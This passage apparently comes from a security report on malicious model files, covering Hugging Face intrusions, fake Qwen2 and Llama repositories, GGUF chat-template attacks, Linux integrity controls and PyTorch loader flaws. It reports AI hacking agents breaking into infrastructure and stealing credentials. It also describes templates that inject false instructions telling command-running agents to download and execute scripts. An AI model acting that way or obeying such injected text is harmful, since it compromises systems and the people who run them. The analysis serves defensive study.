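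Both attacks used features that make datasets more flexible. Large arrays can be kept in separate files, and templates save people from writing out thousands of similar addresses. The developers seem to have considered which websites a dataset might name, but not what else its author could put in the same fields.

#### From one worker to the internal clusters

The agent's code began with the permissions of one worker. According to noze's digest of the timeline, it then started a new container with access to the host machine's files, took full control of that machine and spread to eleven machines in all. A single stolen credential also gave the agent control of several internal clusters, because someone had mistakenly put a shared account in an administrators' group.

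The agent then joined the company's private network, where it could reach 181 devices, and gained permission to change source code. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agent took over four and a half days, including 7,677 on 11 July.

The known losses are small for such a deep intrusion. The agent read some records of searches on the dataset server and five datasets that appear to contain challenges and solutions from tests of hacking ability. Hugging Face found no changes to public models or datasets, and no unauthorised changes to its source code. It closed both routes through the loader, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

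The intrusion is beyond serious doubt, because both the victim and the company whose models carried it out acknowledge it. The details are less certain because they come from Hugging Face's own investigation, and noze points out that no independent forensic report had confirmed them.

noze also argues that the intrusion became serious because of badly managed credentials more than because of flaws in the code. That fits the jump from one machine to several clusters, but the agent first had to get in, and the dataset let it. The file-reading attack also shows that stopping a file from running code may not be enough. It had already given the agent secrets from a production machine before any of the agent's code ran there.

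### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

The campaign with the best evidence of harm to ordinary users began in September 2026. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts on the Hub, most of them disguised as small test versions of Qwen2. Antipov (2026) covered the findings for the Russian news site SecurityLab in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*.

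Loading these models ran the attacker's code only if the user had enabled `trust_remote_code`, and the code then ran before the model loaded. The attack required no software flaw, only users who gave this permission to a stranger. The attacker targeted people who run models on GPU servers using Xinference and GPUStack.

The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of Linux, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, and a later one could break out of a container and take over the host server.

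Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. By 28 October, `qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Hugging Face blocked this repository too, but a copy from another account was still available when Antipov's article appeared on 31 October.

Pluto Security warns that a download doesn't necessarily mean an infected server, but the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency named Pearl, so the mining program was evidently running somewhere. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. None of this identifies a victim by name or shows that every machine was infected through the Hub, but it is much stronger evidence of harm than just finding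 a malicious file.

### An AI agent that robbed itself

On 24 November 2026, a new account on the Hub published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, a fake version of one of Meta's language models. JFrog investigated it, and ThreatRoundup describes the findings. The repository contained three separate routes to running code:

| Route | What it needed to work |
|---|---|
| An `auto_map` entry pointing to the attacker's Python files | A user who set `trust_remote_code=True` |
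| Two pickle files posing as weights | A loader without PyTorch's restrictions |
| A chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text a model reads | A program that filled in the template without a sandbox |

Up-to-date versions of PyTorch and transformers block the second and third routes by default. The attacker may have hoped that at least one would work on a system with weaker protections, such as a model server that fills in templates with ordinary Jinja2.

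The code collected passwords and keys from the computer's settings. It also looked for the token that identifies a program to Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters. It then uploaded what it found to the attacker's repository on the Hub, so the attacker needed no separate server to receive the data.

The code's first victim was the machine it was built on. It ran there 14 seconds after the upload and published the machine's secrets. From these, JFrog concluded that the author was ARTEX, an AI agent designed for hacking and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The leak included the agent's API key, database password and task list. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

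Five hours later, the same account, under a different name, uploaded `mistral-7b-utterance`. It contained no weights or pickles, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no stolen data from anyone else, so there is no known victim. The code was meant to steal strangers' passwords, so the campaign was more than a proof of concept, but it seems to have failed.

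### How common are harmful models?

Two days later, on 26 November, a researcher using the name Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub for the Malspark project. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models, or about one for every 655,000 repositories. All five were in GGUF format, and together they had been downloaded 2,428 times.

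The method could find only certain kinds of attack. Düzgün looked for harmful text in chat templates and for hidden data after the last tensor in a GGUF file, which programs that load the model don't read. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) gives the number of templates as 572,184. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the Hub had 226,310 repositories with GGUF files. Counting only those repositories, the rate is about one in 45,000. Neither check could detect harmful pickles or Python files, which most of the other known attacks used.

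Loading any of the five models did nothing harmful. Two of them, from an account named Mir2k, had a Windows program hidden at the end of the file. Their templates included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program, but the user still had to copy the command and run it. Mir2k added the instruction only on the day of the scan, so people who downloaded the models earlier got the hidden program without it.

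The other three models came from an account named timdedid and were aimed at AI agents that can run commands. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false instruction to download and run a script. The instruction would have had no effect without an agent that had permission to run commands.

Düzgün's title counts more than 2,400 victims, but the evidence doesn't support that number. As Düzgün acknowledges, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and many people who downloaded the files may never have run the command. Attackers can also inflate download counts. Claw Times reports that the security company HiddenLayer distrusted a fake OpenAI repository's count of 244,000 downloads, partly because most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository seemed to be automatically generated.

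Faisal reports that Hugging Face disabled the five models soon after the scan, but a copy was still available on Ollama, another service for sharing models.

The true number of attacks is probably higher than the scan suggests. The scan covered only what was online that day, so it missed the repositories that Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier. It also covered only public model repositories, so it would have missed the dataset used by the intruder at Hugging Face and any harmful checkpoint at ByteDance, which would have been on the company's own storage.

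## Why do integrity policies treat these files as data?

Linux can check every program before it starts, but these checks usually don't stop a harmful checkpoint. They apply when the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, starts a program or loads machine code, and opening a checkpoint involves neither.

Two parts of the Linux kernel enforce integrity policies. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) records file hashes and can refuse access to a file that fails a check. Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) allows or blocks execution based on where a file came from and how the system protects it.

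### What the kernel does during a load

Programs can't open files or start other programs by themselves. They have to ask the kernel, through requests known as *system calls*. Suppose a user runs a script named `resume.py`, which opens `checkpoint.pth` with an unrestricted `torch.load`, and the pickle in that file calls `print("hello")`. Leaving out routine requests, the kernel does the following:

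| Step | What the kernel does | System call | Is this execution, to the kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the program `python3` | `execve` | Yes |
| 2 | Loads the compiled libraries of Python and PyTorch into executable memory | `mmap` | Yes |
| 3 | Opens and reads `resume.py` | `openat`, `read` | No |
| 4 | Opens `checkpoint.pth` for reading | `openat` | No |
| 5 | Copies the file's bytes into Python's memory | `read` | No |
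| 6 | Sends "hello" to the screen | `write` | No |

The unpickler runs the pickle between steps 5 and 6. It finds `print` and calls it using machine code that the kernel already approved in steps 1 and 2. No system call occurs when bytes from the checkpoint begin to control what Python does. Some loaders map a checkpoint into memory instead of copying it, but they map it as readable, not executable.

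A pickle that starts another program causes a new `execve`. If that program is the system's own command shell, the kernel will probably allow it. If it is an unapproved download, such as the remote-control program that Rapid7 traced, IPE can block it. An integrity policy can therefore stop some attacks at this later stage, but the attacker may not need another program, because Python alone can read passwords and send them over the network.

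### The events that IMA and IPE act on

An IMA rule combines an action with an event. According to IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax*, the main actions are to measure a file, which adds its hash to a log, and to *appraise* it, which compares it with a stored hash or signature. A measurement never blocks access, while a failed appraisal can. Three events matter here:

- `BPRM_CHECK` occurs when a process is about to run a file as a program (step 1).
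- `MMAP_CHECK` occurs when a process maps a file into memory. The built-in policies limit it to executable memory (step 2).
- `FILE_CHECK` occurs when a process opens a file, and a rule can limit it to reading (steps 3 and 4).

IMA can therefore measure a checkpoint, but only if a `FILE_CHECK` rule covers it. The built-in policy `tcb` has such a rule. It is named after the "trusted computing base", the parts of a system that its security depends on. According to *IMA Policy* in the IMA documentation, `tcb` measures all programs that run, all files mapped for execution, and all files that root, Linux's administrator account, opens for reading.

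Whether `tcb` covers a checkpoint thus depends on who loads it. IMA records the checkpoint's hash, along with those of the programs, if a training job runs as root, as many jobs in containers do, but not if a researcher loads the checkpoint from an ordinary account. The policy also leaves out tmpfs, an in-memory filesystem that often holds temporary files. If a job copies its checkpoint there for faster loading, IMA does not measure the copy, even when the job runs as root.

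An administrator can extend this to every account:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ
```

This measures every file that anyone opens only for reading. A rule can't select files by path or name, but it can select them by filesystem, owner or security label. An administrator who keeps checkpoints on a separate disk could measure or appraise only that disk. Another built-in policy, `appraise_tcb`, appraises every file that root owns, including any checkpoints.

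IPE has no such option. Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* lists seven operations that a policy can control. One is execution, and the others cover firmware, kernel modules, replacement kernels and their startup files, policies, and certificates. None applies when an ordinary program reads a file. The documentation lists this as a known limitation for Python scripts, which IPE treats as "merely text files that are read". Python reads pickle files in the same way, although most aren't text.

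IPE's developers considered controlling reads, since they designed it for a locked-down system on which certain critical data files would also need protection. According to the design notes in the Linux kernel documentation, a policy can verify every execution but not every read, because a working system also has to open files that can't be verified, such as a log that changes all day. A policy for reads therefore needs some way to select the files that matter. The notes sketch a rule that refuses unverified files with the label `critical_t`, but reading isn't one of the available operations. Even if it were, someone would first have to work out which files can act as programs and label them.

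IPE is also not well suited to a research cluster. Its documentation recommends it for devices with one fixed purpose, such as a network firewall, where the owner supplies all the software. Machine code that a program generates in memory while running is not backed by a file, so it fails every test of origin that IPE offers, and a strict policy could stop the program from working.

### Code depends on its reader

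Four programs could make much the same requests to open and read a harmful checkpoint, even though only one of them executes the instructions in its pickle. A hashing tool computes a short string from the file's bytes, and a copying tool writes them to another disk. Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, lists the pickle's instructions without executing them. An unrestricted `torch.load` executes them, which prints "hello".

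A compiled program can also be read as data, as when the hashing tool reads `python3`, but the kernel has to take part before it can run. The processor runs machine code only from memory marked as executable, and a process needs the kernel to mark it. IMA and IPE do their checks at that point. A pickle never needs executable memory, because it stays in ordinary memory as the unpickler's input while the processor runs the unpickler's machine code.

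Linux's execute permission doesn't stop a checkpoint from running code either. It controls whether the kernel may run a file directly, but Python loads the checkpoint and needs only permission to read it. Removing the execute permission therefore changes nothing, and adding it doesn't turn the checkpoint into a program the kernel can start.

Mickaël Salaün, the kernel developer behind Linux's newer check for scripts, ran into the same problem when a colleague asked which files the check should cover. Salaün (2024) replied in *exec* that "the line between data and code is blurry". He pointed out that PostScript is a programming language, though people mostly use it to draw pages, and that a configuration file can change what a program does. An administrator, he added, can even set up Linux to treat a picture as executable, with the kernel handing it to a viewer.

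Salaün proposed that an interpreter should check a file as code if someone could abuse the file's format to leak or modify arbitrary files, or to make arbitrary system calls. This practical test leaves out bugs in the program that reads the format.

Pickle clearly counts as code under Salaün's test, so the test is more useful than asking whether a file looks like a program. But the test applies to formats, and whether a model file is code also depends on the loader. A YAML file with a Python tag is code to PyYAML's unsafe loader but not to the safe one, and a Hydra configuration becomes code only when the application passes it to `instantiate()`. Applying the test to a format together with the program that reads it would be more accurate. The kernel can't do that because it has no information about what a process will do with the bytes it reads.

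### Why hashing every checkpoint doesn't solve it

IMA can measure any file, so an administrator could hash everything instead of deciding which files count as code. A hash is useful if there is something to compare it with. This can be the case for a published model, because the publisher releases the file once, so its hash stays the same and a verifier can keep it on a list of approved files.

A checkpoint from a running job has no such history. Suppose a job saves one at 14:00, crashes, and restarts from it at 15:05. IMA measures the file when the job opens it, and the verifier receives an unknown hash. The verifier would also receive an unknown hash if a colleague had altered the file at 14:30, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Rejecting unknown hashes would stop every restart, but accepting them would let the altered file through. This is part of the reason IMA's documentation advises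 against measuring files that change often.

The missing value has to come from whoever wrote the checkpoint. The training job could sign the file or send its hash to the verifier, and the verifier would then depend on the job and its keys.

An IMA rule with the action `hash` makes the kernel store a hash with each new file, so that a later appraisal has a value to compare. Someone who removes the disk and edits a checkpoint on another computer can replace the stored hash too, because calculating it requires no secret key. An insider who can already write to the checkpoint folder doesn't need to replace the hash, because the kernel will store one for the insider's file as it would for any other.

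The bytes that Python receives can also differ from those that IMA hashes. Some cloud storage appears as an ordinary folder through FUSE, which lets a normal program act as a filesystem. That program may supply different bytes after the kernel has opened the file. IMA never trusts a FUSE filesystem mounted by an ordinary user, but it trusts one mounted by an administrator unless the startup settings include the policy `fail_securely`.

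#### The cost of hashing

Hashing also takes time. A checkpoint that includes the optimizer's state commonly uses 14 bytes for each parameter (learned number): 2 for the weight itself, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 for each of two running averages that the optimizer keeps. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 980 GB to hash.

```
70 billion × 14 bytes = 980 GB
980 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 490 seconds
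```

With an ordinary IMA hash, the kernel reads the whole file before the program receives any of it. For a checkpoint of about 1 TB, this takes just over eight minutes at an assumed speed of 2 GB per second, or about 33 minutes at 0.5 GB per second. If the checkpoint doesn't fit in memory, the kernel has to read much of it from disk twice.

Large jobs usually split their checkpoints, which reduces the delay. With 64 machines that each hash an equal share at 2 GB per second, the wait is under eight seconds. IMA also rehashes a file on the same machine only if the file has changed. A big cluster could probably tolerate the delay, so it seems a weaker objection than the lack of an expected value.

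Nearly all of that time is spent hashing inert numbers. The pickle in the archive might take a fraction of a second to hash, but IMA hashes whole files and doesn't look inside a ZIP archive.

#### What fs-verity changes

fs-verity is a Linux feature that spreads out the cost of checking a file. It divides the file into small blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until a single hash at the top represents the whole file. This structure is called a Merkle tree. When a program reads part of the file, the kernel checks only the blocks involved and the hashes above them.

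An IMA rule with `digest_type=verity` records a hash based on the root of the file's fs-verity Merkle tree, so the program can start reading almost at once. Building the tree after the checkpoint is saved still requires reading all 980 GB once. With 32-byte hashes, the tree takes up about 7.7 GB. The filesystem must also support fs-verity, and if it isn't enabled for a file, IMA logs zeros in place of the hash.

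Nobody can edit a file once fs-verity protects it, but someone who can write to the folder may be able to replace it with a new file that has its own hash tree. The new file's top hash is different, so the verifier again needs the expected hash to detect the change. IPE can permit files by their fs-verity hash or signature, but it applies those rules to execution, not to Python reading a checkpoint.

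### Four ways to catch these files

Developers can use several existing tools to bring interpreted code under a policy, or they could build one based on file names. The table shows how each would handle a pickle, a YAML file that names a callable, and a Python file that the transformers library has saved in its module cache.

| Tool | Pickle checkpoint | YAML file | Cached `.py` file |
|---|---|---|---|
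| `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` | Missed, unless the loader's developers add the check | Missed, for the same reason | Missed by standard Python; a modified Python can refuse it |
| Python audit events | Reports each name the pickle looks up | No event for YAML itself; reports some of what the callable does | Reports the import |
| `noexec` mount | Missed | Missed | Missed, though it blocks compiled libraries |
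| File extension | Catches the usual endings, with errors both ways | Can't separate plain settings from calls | Catches ordinary imports |

#### AT_EXECVE_CHECK

A user can run a Python script in two ways. Typing `./script.py` asks the kernel to execute the file, so the kernel checks it. Typing `python script.py` starts Python, which then reads the script as data. Salaün (2024), in *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)*, set out to make both commands subject to the same restrictions. Linux 6.14 added the result, a flag named `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`, which works like this:

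1. Python opens the script.
2. Before running it, Python passes the open file to the kernel with the flag set.
3. The kernel applies the checks it would apply to a program, including file permissions and any IMA or IPE rules, but doesn't start anything.
4. The kernel returns the result, and Python runs the script or refuses to.

Administrators use settings called *securebits* to decide whether interpreters should act on the result of the check. By default, an interpreter runs the check but ignores the result, so administrators can find out what would break before enforcing it. IPE needed its own change to take part in the check, which Huang submitted in November 2025 (Huang 2025, *ipe*).

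The kernel can't make an interpreter use the flag, and standard Python doesn't use it. In the Python forum thread *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, someone offered to add the support. The reply was that such a feature would imply a promise of complete security that the project doesn't have the staff to keep. People who want one can build their own version of Python with the necessary checks.

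In principle, the flag covers pickles too. According to *Executability check* in the Linux kernel documentation, programs should check all files that contain executable code "from the point of view of the interpreter". An unpickler is an interpreter that runs a pickle as code, but someone writing a function to load saved objects is unlikely to think of it that way. A developer who did think of checkpoints as programs would probably restrict the callables a checkpoint can use, as PyTorch's developers did, before considering a kernel check.

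The check also works only on a regular file, while Python's unpickler accepts bytes from any source, including a network connection or an entry in a ZIP archive. PyTorch could check the whole archive in `torch.load` before opening it, but every legitimate checkpoint would then need execute permission, which anyone able to write the file could normally grant. A stricter IMA or IPE rule would require an approved hash or signature, and a new checkpoint has neither unless the training job supplies it.

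PyYAML's unsafe loader could make the check when it reads a YAML file, but a Hydra program has usually finished reading the file by the time it calls `instantiate()`. It then has only a dictionary of settings, which the kernel can't check.

The flag suits the cached `.py` file best, because Python opens that file to run it. A modified Python could refuse to import anything from the module cache that the policy hadn't approved. This would also block custom code that the user had knowingly allowed with `trust_remote_code=True`. Administrators may want that on a server where only they should decide what runs.

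When the kernel runs a program directly, it stops others from writing to the file. It doesn't do this while an interpreter reads a script, so even if the interpreter checks the script first, someone could change it just after the check. The August 2025 patch proposal *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)* aimed to prevent such changes.

#### Python's audit events

Python can report some of its own actions to an *audit hook*, a function that an administrator supplies. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed this system, and Python 3.8 introduced it. A hook can record an action or stop it by raising an error.

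Python documentation's *Audit events table* includes an event made for this problem, `pickle.find_class`. It gives the module and name that a pickle is looking up. The following hook shows them on the screen:

```python
import sys

def hook(event, args):
    if event == "pickle.find_class":
        print("name in pickle:", *args)

sys.addaudithook(hook)
```

With the "hello" pickle, this prints `name in pickle: builtins print`, and then the pickle prints "hello". The hook runs before the call to `print`, so it could have prevented that call.

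An audit hook covers every library in the process that uses Python's standard unpickler, including joblib and NumPy, without any change to their code. However, it is hard to decide which names to allow. Harmless PyTorch checkpoints also trigger the `pickle.find_class` event, for example when the unpickler looks up the function that rebuilds tensors. Python programs often use pickle to pass objects between their own processes, so the hook receives those names too. Because the event doesn't include the file name, an administrator would have to write one allowlist for the whole program. A loader that replaces `find_class` with its own lookup may not trigger the event.

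Python has no equivalent event for YAML. If a tag makes Python import a new module or run an operating-system command, the hook receives the event for that action. The `print` example from the section on YAML triggers neither event, because `print` is in a module that Python has already loaded.

Coverage is better for the cached `.py` file. Python reports the import, and Dower's proposal added a separate interface for opening files that contain code. An administrator's version of Python can use that interface to check each module's signature before running the module.

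None of this confines code that has already started. Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* (2022) warns that malicious code can easily disable or bypass hooks added from within Python, like the one above. A security hook should be built into the interpreter and start before any Python code. For a pickle, such a hook works best by refusing dangerous names before they can be called. If it lets one through, later events may come too late.

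#### noexec mounts

If an administrator mounts a filesystem with the `noexec` option, the kernel does not start programs from it or map its files into executable memory. This seems ideal for a disk of checkpoints, which should never need to be executed.

The `noexec` mount option has no effect on a pickle or a YAML file, because Python only reads them. It doesn't stop the cached `.py` file either. The kernel refuses to run `./script.py` from a `noexec` disk but allows `python script.py`, and an import works like the second command. The Python developer Christian Heimes (2020), who was planning a restricted version of Python that would close this gap, wrote that an early form of Salaün's check would make it easier to block imports from `noexec` filesystems.

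Mounting a disk with `noexec` stops Python from loading compiled libraries stored on it. Some model repositories include such libraries, as do many of the fast kernels that transformers can fetch from the Hub. `noexec` also prevents a harmful pickle from saving a program on that disk and running it, but the pickle can still use another disk that allows execution, or do everything in Python. On a disk that holds only weights, `noexec` has almost no downside and is worth using, as long as nobody relies on it to make the checkpoints safe.

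#### File extensions

The simplest proposal is to treat files with certain extensions as code. IMA can't do this on its own because its rules don't accept file names, so another program would have to do it, or an administrator would have to label the files for IMA to recognise.

A list of pickle extensions such as `.pkl`, `.pt`, `.pth` and `.ckpt` would catch most of the pickle files that people share openly. It would also flag the hundreds of files that Qin and colleagues found with pickle-like extensions that don't need pickle, and it would miss the pickles inside NVIDIA's `.nemo` archives. An attacker can also evade the list by using a different extension. `torch.load` opens whatever file the program gives it, so if a script loads `latest.dat`, the pickle inside runs just as it would from `latest.pth`.

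The `.yaml` extension barely indicates whether loading a file can run code. A file that sets the number of layers and a file that names a function to call can both be called `config.yaml`. If a policy treated every YAML file as code, someone would have to approve every change to a learning rate.

Extensions work much better for Python files because Python's normal import system uses them to find modules. If someone renames `modeling_resnet.py` to `modeling_resnet.txt`, an ordinary import no longer finds it. A program can still read the text file and run its contents with `exec`, but then the program's developer has chosen to treat text as code.

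## What did PyTorch's weights_only default fix, and what still gets through?

Since PyTorch 2.6, `torch.load` has by default refused any checkpoint that references a function or class outside a short approved list. This stops the usual attack, in which a pickle calls a dangerous Python function. But researchers have found two serious flaws in the restricted loader. Some ordinary checkpoints also need classes that aren't on the list, which gives people a reason to turn the restriction off.

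### A second pickle machine

With `weights_only=True`, `torch.load` uses PyTorch's own unpickler, which is based on the one in Python's source code. In version 2.6.0, this unpickler (*_weights_only_unpickler.py*) handles 34 of pickle's 68 opcodes and raises an error for any other.

The most important change is to GLOBAL, the opcode that looks up a function or class by name. The restricted unpickler joins the module and function names, for example into `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2`, and looks for the result in a dictionary of approved objects. It never imports anything, and loading stops if the name isn't in the dictionary.

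The built-in dictionary contains the tensor and storage classes, number types, and about a dozen tensor-rebuilding functions that a `state_dict` of plain tensors needs. It also has a few general-purpose Python entries, such as ordered dictionaries, sets, complex numbers, and the text-encoding function that some pickles use for raw bytes.

Because the name has to match exactly, aliases such as `enum.bltns.print`, the weakness of Hydra's draft blocklist, don't work here.

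The developers also restricted most of the other opcodes that act on objects:

| Opcode | Python's unpickler | PyTorch's restricted unpickler in 2.6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports a module and finds any name in it | Finds only approved names and imports nothing |
| REDUCE | Calls any callable | Calls only approved callables |
| NEWOBJ (creates an object from a class) | Accepts any class | Accepts only approved classes |
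| BUILD | Restores the state of any object | Restores only objects of approved types |
| APPEND | Adds to any object that has a suitable method | Adds only to lists |
| SETITEM | Sets an entry in any object that allows it | Does the same |

The check on GLOBAL already blocks everything unapproved, but REDUCE needs its own check because an approved function might return another function, which the pickle could then call. SETITEM had no check, and this later turned out to be a vulnerability.

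### Where the "hello" pickle stops

Suppose someone puts the 29-byte "hello" pickle from earlier into a checkpoint's `data.pkl`. It begins with GLOBAL and the names `builtins` and `print`. The restricted unpickler looks for `builtins.print` in its allowlist, doesn't find it and raises an error. It stops with the stack still empty, before reading the text "hello" or reaching REDUCE, so only the error appears on the screen.

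PyTorch's error message includes the refused name and instructions for approving it. For this file, it suggests `torch.serialization.add_safe_globals([print])`, but only if the user trusts the function. Loading the file again after running that line still wouldn't print "hello", because the restricted unpickler doesn't handle STRING, the old opcode this pickle uses for text. If the author had saved the same object with protocol 2, PyTorch's usual choice, the second attempt would print "hello".

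### From an option to the default

PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* introduced the restricted unpickler in 2022 but left it off by default. The change also added an environment variable that could turn it on for a whole program. For the next two years, the restriction helped only people who knew about it or whose libraries used it.

In version 2.4, the developers added a warning that the default would change. They merged the change in the autumn of 2024, at first only for the nightly builds, which are daily test versions. When they announced it that November, they cited the sabotage at ByteDance as an example of the danger but promised only an incremental improvement in safety. The new default reached ordinary users with version 2.6, on 29 January 2025. In the release announcement, PyTorch (2025) called it an important security improvement that would also break compatibility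 with existing code.

According to PyTorch, the new default doesn't apply when a program uses the `pickle_module` argument to give `torch.load` a replacement for Python's pickle module.

### Checkpoints that stopped loading

A `state_dict` of plain tensors still loads as before. Many checkpoints also contain other objects, which caused most of the problems.

A training script can easily save a NumPy value by mistake, for example by calculating its best accuracy with NumPy and storing the result with the weights. The value prints like any other number, but pickle saves it with a call to a NumPy function. PyTorch's developers left such functions off the approved list because, according to a comment in the source code, they don't control NumPy's functions.

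Whole saved models are harder to fix because the pickle names the classes of the model and its layers, and the restricted unpickler rejects the first one it reaches. For old checkpoints like these, PyTorch recommends `weights_only=False`, which restores the ordinary unpickler and its risks. Someone who downloaded the file sees the same error as someone who made it, but the advice is sensible only for the person who made it.

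For a class or two, users can extend the list instead. `add_safe_globals` approves something for the rest of the program's run, unless the program clears the list, while `safe_globals` approves it for one block of code:

```python
with torch.serialization.safe_globals([RunSettings]):
    checkpoint = torch.load("checkpoint.pth")
```

Here `RunSettings` is a class from the user's own training script. The program has to import or define it first, because the unpickler won't.

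A third function, `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint`, reads the pickle without running it and lists the names that nobody has approved yet. For a "hello" checkpoint in protocol 2, the list would contain `builtins.print`, which a file of weights doesn't need. The function can therefore help users spot an attack as well as fix an error.

The list of names to approve can be incomplete, because some types appear only while the pickle is running. PyTorch gives NumPy's data types as an example. A user can approve every name on the list, try loading the file again, and get a new error about `numpy.dtypes.Float32DType`, which wasn't on the list. Approving that class as well solves the problem.

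Names can also change between versions of a library. In *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, the forum user stoneMason101 approved the NumPy function named in PyTorch's error message, then got the same error again. Someone replied that the cause might be NumPy's renaming of the module `np.core` to `np._core`. The source code makes this plausible, because PyTorch lists an approved function under its name in the installed version of NumPy, while an older checkpoint uses the old name. The remedy is to approve the function and its old name as a pair, but the error message doesn't mention this.

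PyTorch's restricted unpickler refuses anything from the modules `sys`, `os`, `posix` and `nt`, even if a user has approved it. This blocklist doesn't include `builtins`, so a user can approve `print`, but also `exec`, which runs any Python code.

### A file that reached another loader

PyTorch can also save models as TorchScript files. A TorchScript file contains a model's methods as well as its weights, so that the model can run without Python. The file is a program by design, though it is written in TorchScript's own operations.

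Zhou and Song (2025), both from Alibaba Cloud, reported in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the DEF CON security conference, that `torch.load` accepted TorchScript files even with `weights_only=True`. It passed these files to the TorchScript loader, where the restricted unpickler's rules no longer applied. The researchers then found several weaknesses in TorchScript itself and managed to run their own code.

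This flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affects every version up to 2.5.1. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The developers fixed it in version 2.6.0 by stopping `torch.load` from using the TorchScript loader when `weights_only` is on.

PyTorch's developers made the same design error as vLLM's developers did with `trust_remote_code`. The check worked, but one route bypassed it. The error was worse in PyTorch because it affected users who were trying to protect themselves. According to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), the advisory's original text, PyTorch's documentation described loading with `weights_only=True` as safe, so these users had turned the option on.

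The public record of the flaw appeared on 18 April 2025, eleven weeks after the release of PyTorch 2.6, which included both the new default and the fix. Adding `weights_only=True` to every call in 2.5.1 did not fix the flaw, so updating PyTorch is more important than editing old code.

### Numbers written outside a tensor

The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, is in the restricted unpickler, and an attacker can exploit it without calling a forbidden function. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes two errors that cause it.

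One vulnerability involves storage size. The pickle records how many numbers each storage holds, but the vulnerable versions of PyTorch didn't properly check that count against the data in the archive. If the pickle listed a million numbers and the storage's entry in the archive held only two, PyTorch could produce a tensor that seemed to have a million elements but had memory for only two. Reading past the second element returns whatever else the program has in memory, and writing past it overwrites that memory.

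The other error is that the unpickler didn't check what SETITEM was modifying. This opcode normally adds an entry to a dictionary, but Python uses the same notation to change a number in a tensor, so a pickle could also use it to write to a tensor while the file was still loading. An attacker could presumably combine the two errors, using the first to create a tensor that is too long and the second to write to it.

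Overwriting a program's memory can crash it, and a skilled attacker may be able to use this to take control of the process. An allowlist of callables can't prevent this, because the pickle calls only functions that PyTorch approved, and the harm comes from the values passed to them.

OSV rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.10.0 as the first fixed version. Ji'an Zhou, one of the two researchers who found the TorchScript flaw, also found this one. OSV says the corruption could "potentially" lead to arbitrary code execution. That caution is reasonable because such an attack usually has to be tailored to the particular program and its memory layout, while an ordinary malicious pickle works on almost any machine with one call.

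*New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes a mismatch between claimed and actual storage size. Cherny, who works for the security company Cato Networks, reported it to PyTorch's security team in December 2025. The team closed the report as out of scope on 29 January 2026, two days after the advisory for CVE-2026-24747 came out. The article doesn't give a CVE number for the flaw, but its description matches the first error so closely that the two are probably the same.

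Some people will be running the old code for a long time. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, packaged in two Debian releases, as still vulnerable. Version 2.6.0 has the restrictive default and the TorchScript fix, so its users might well think they don't need another update.

#### What PyTorch now promises

In October 2025, PyTorch's developers added the limits of `weights_only=True` to the documentation. They say the setting makes remote code execution harder but doesn't guard against denial of service, where a file crashes the program or uses up its resources. They also try to prevent memory corruption during loading but can't rule it out.

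They also warn about problems after loading. A sparse tensor stores only its nonzero numbers and their positions. If a position lies beyond the end of the tensor, a later calculation may read or write outside the tensor's memory. In newer versions, `torch.load` checks the positions in every sparse tensor when `weights_only` is on, which can be slow for large checkpoints. This doesn't help a program that loads positions and values as two plain tensors and combines them into a sparse tensor itself. The file contains no sparse tensor for `torch.load` to check, so the program has to check the positions.

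The current documentation for PyTorch's *torch.load* opens with a warning never to load data from an untrusted source. This may be too strict for plain weights on a current version, where an attacker now has to find a new memory flaw instead of just naming a function. But the developers aren't prepared to guarantee that *weights_only* is safe, which is understandable after two serious flaws in a year.

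### Programs that switch the restriction off

An attacker doesn't need a flaw if the program calls `torch.load` with `weights_only=False`. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many programs do this. PyTorch's developers offer a tool, TorchFix, that finds `torch.load` calls that don't set the option, but that check doesn't cover calls that explicitly set it to `False`. The available evidence comes from individual projects.

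When the unpickler refuses a checkpoint, PyTorch's error message offers two options. The first is to rerun `torch.load` with `weights_only=False`, which, according to the message, "will likely succeed" but can result in arbitrary code execution, so it is only for files from a trusted source. The second is to approve the blocked class. The first option takes one edit and nearly always works, whereas the second may take several rounds and, as stoneMason101 found, may not work at all. A researcher who wants to get a training run going again will probably choose the first despite the clear warning.

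#### Libraries with their own default

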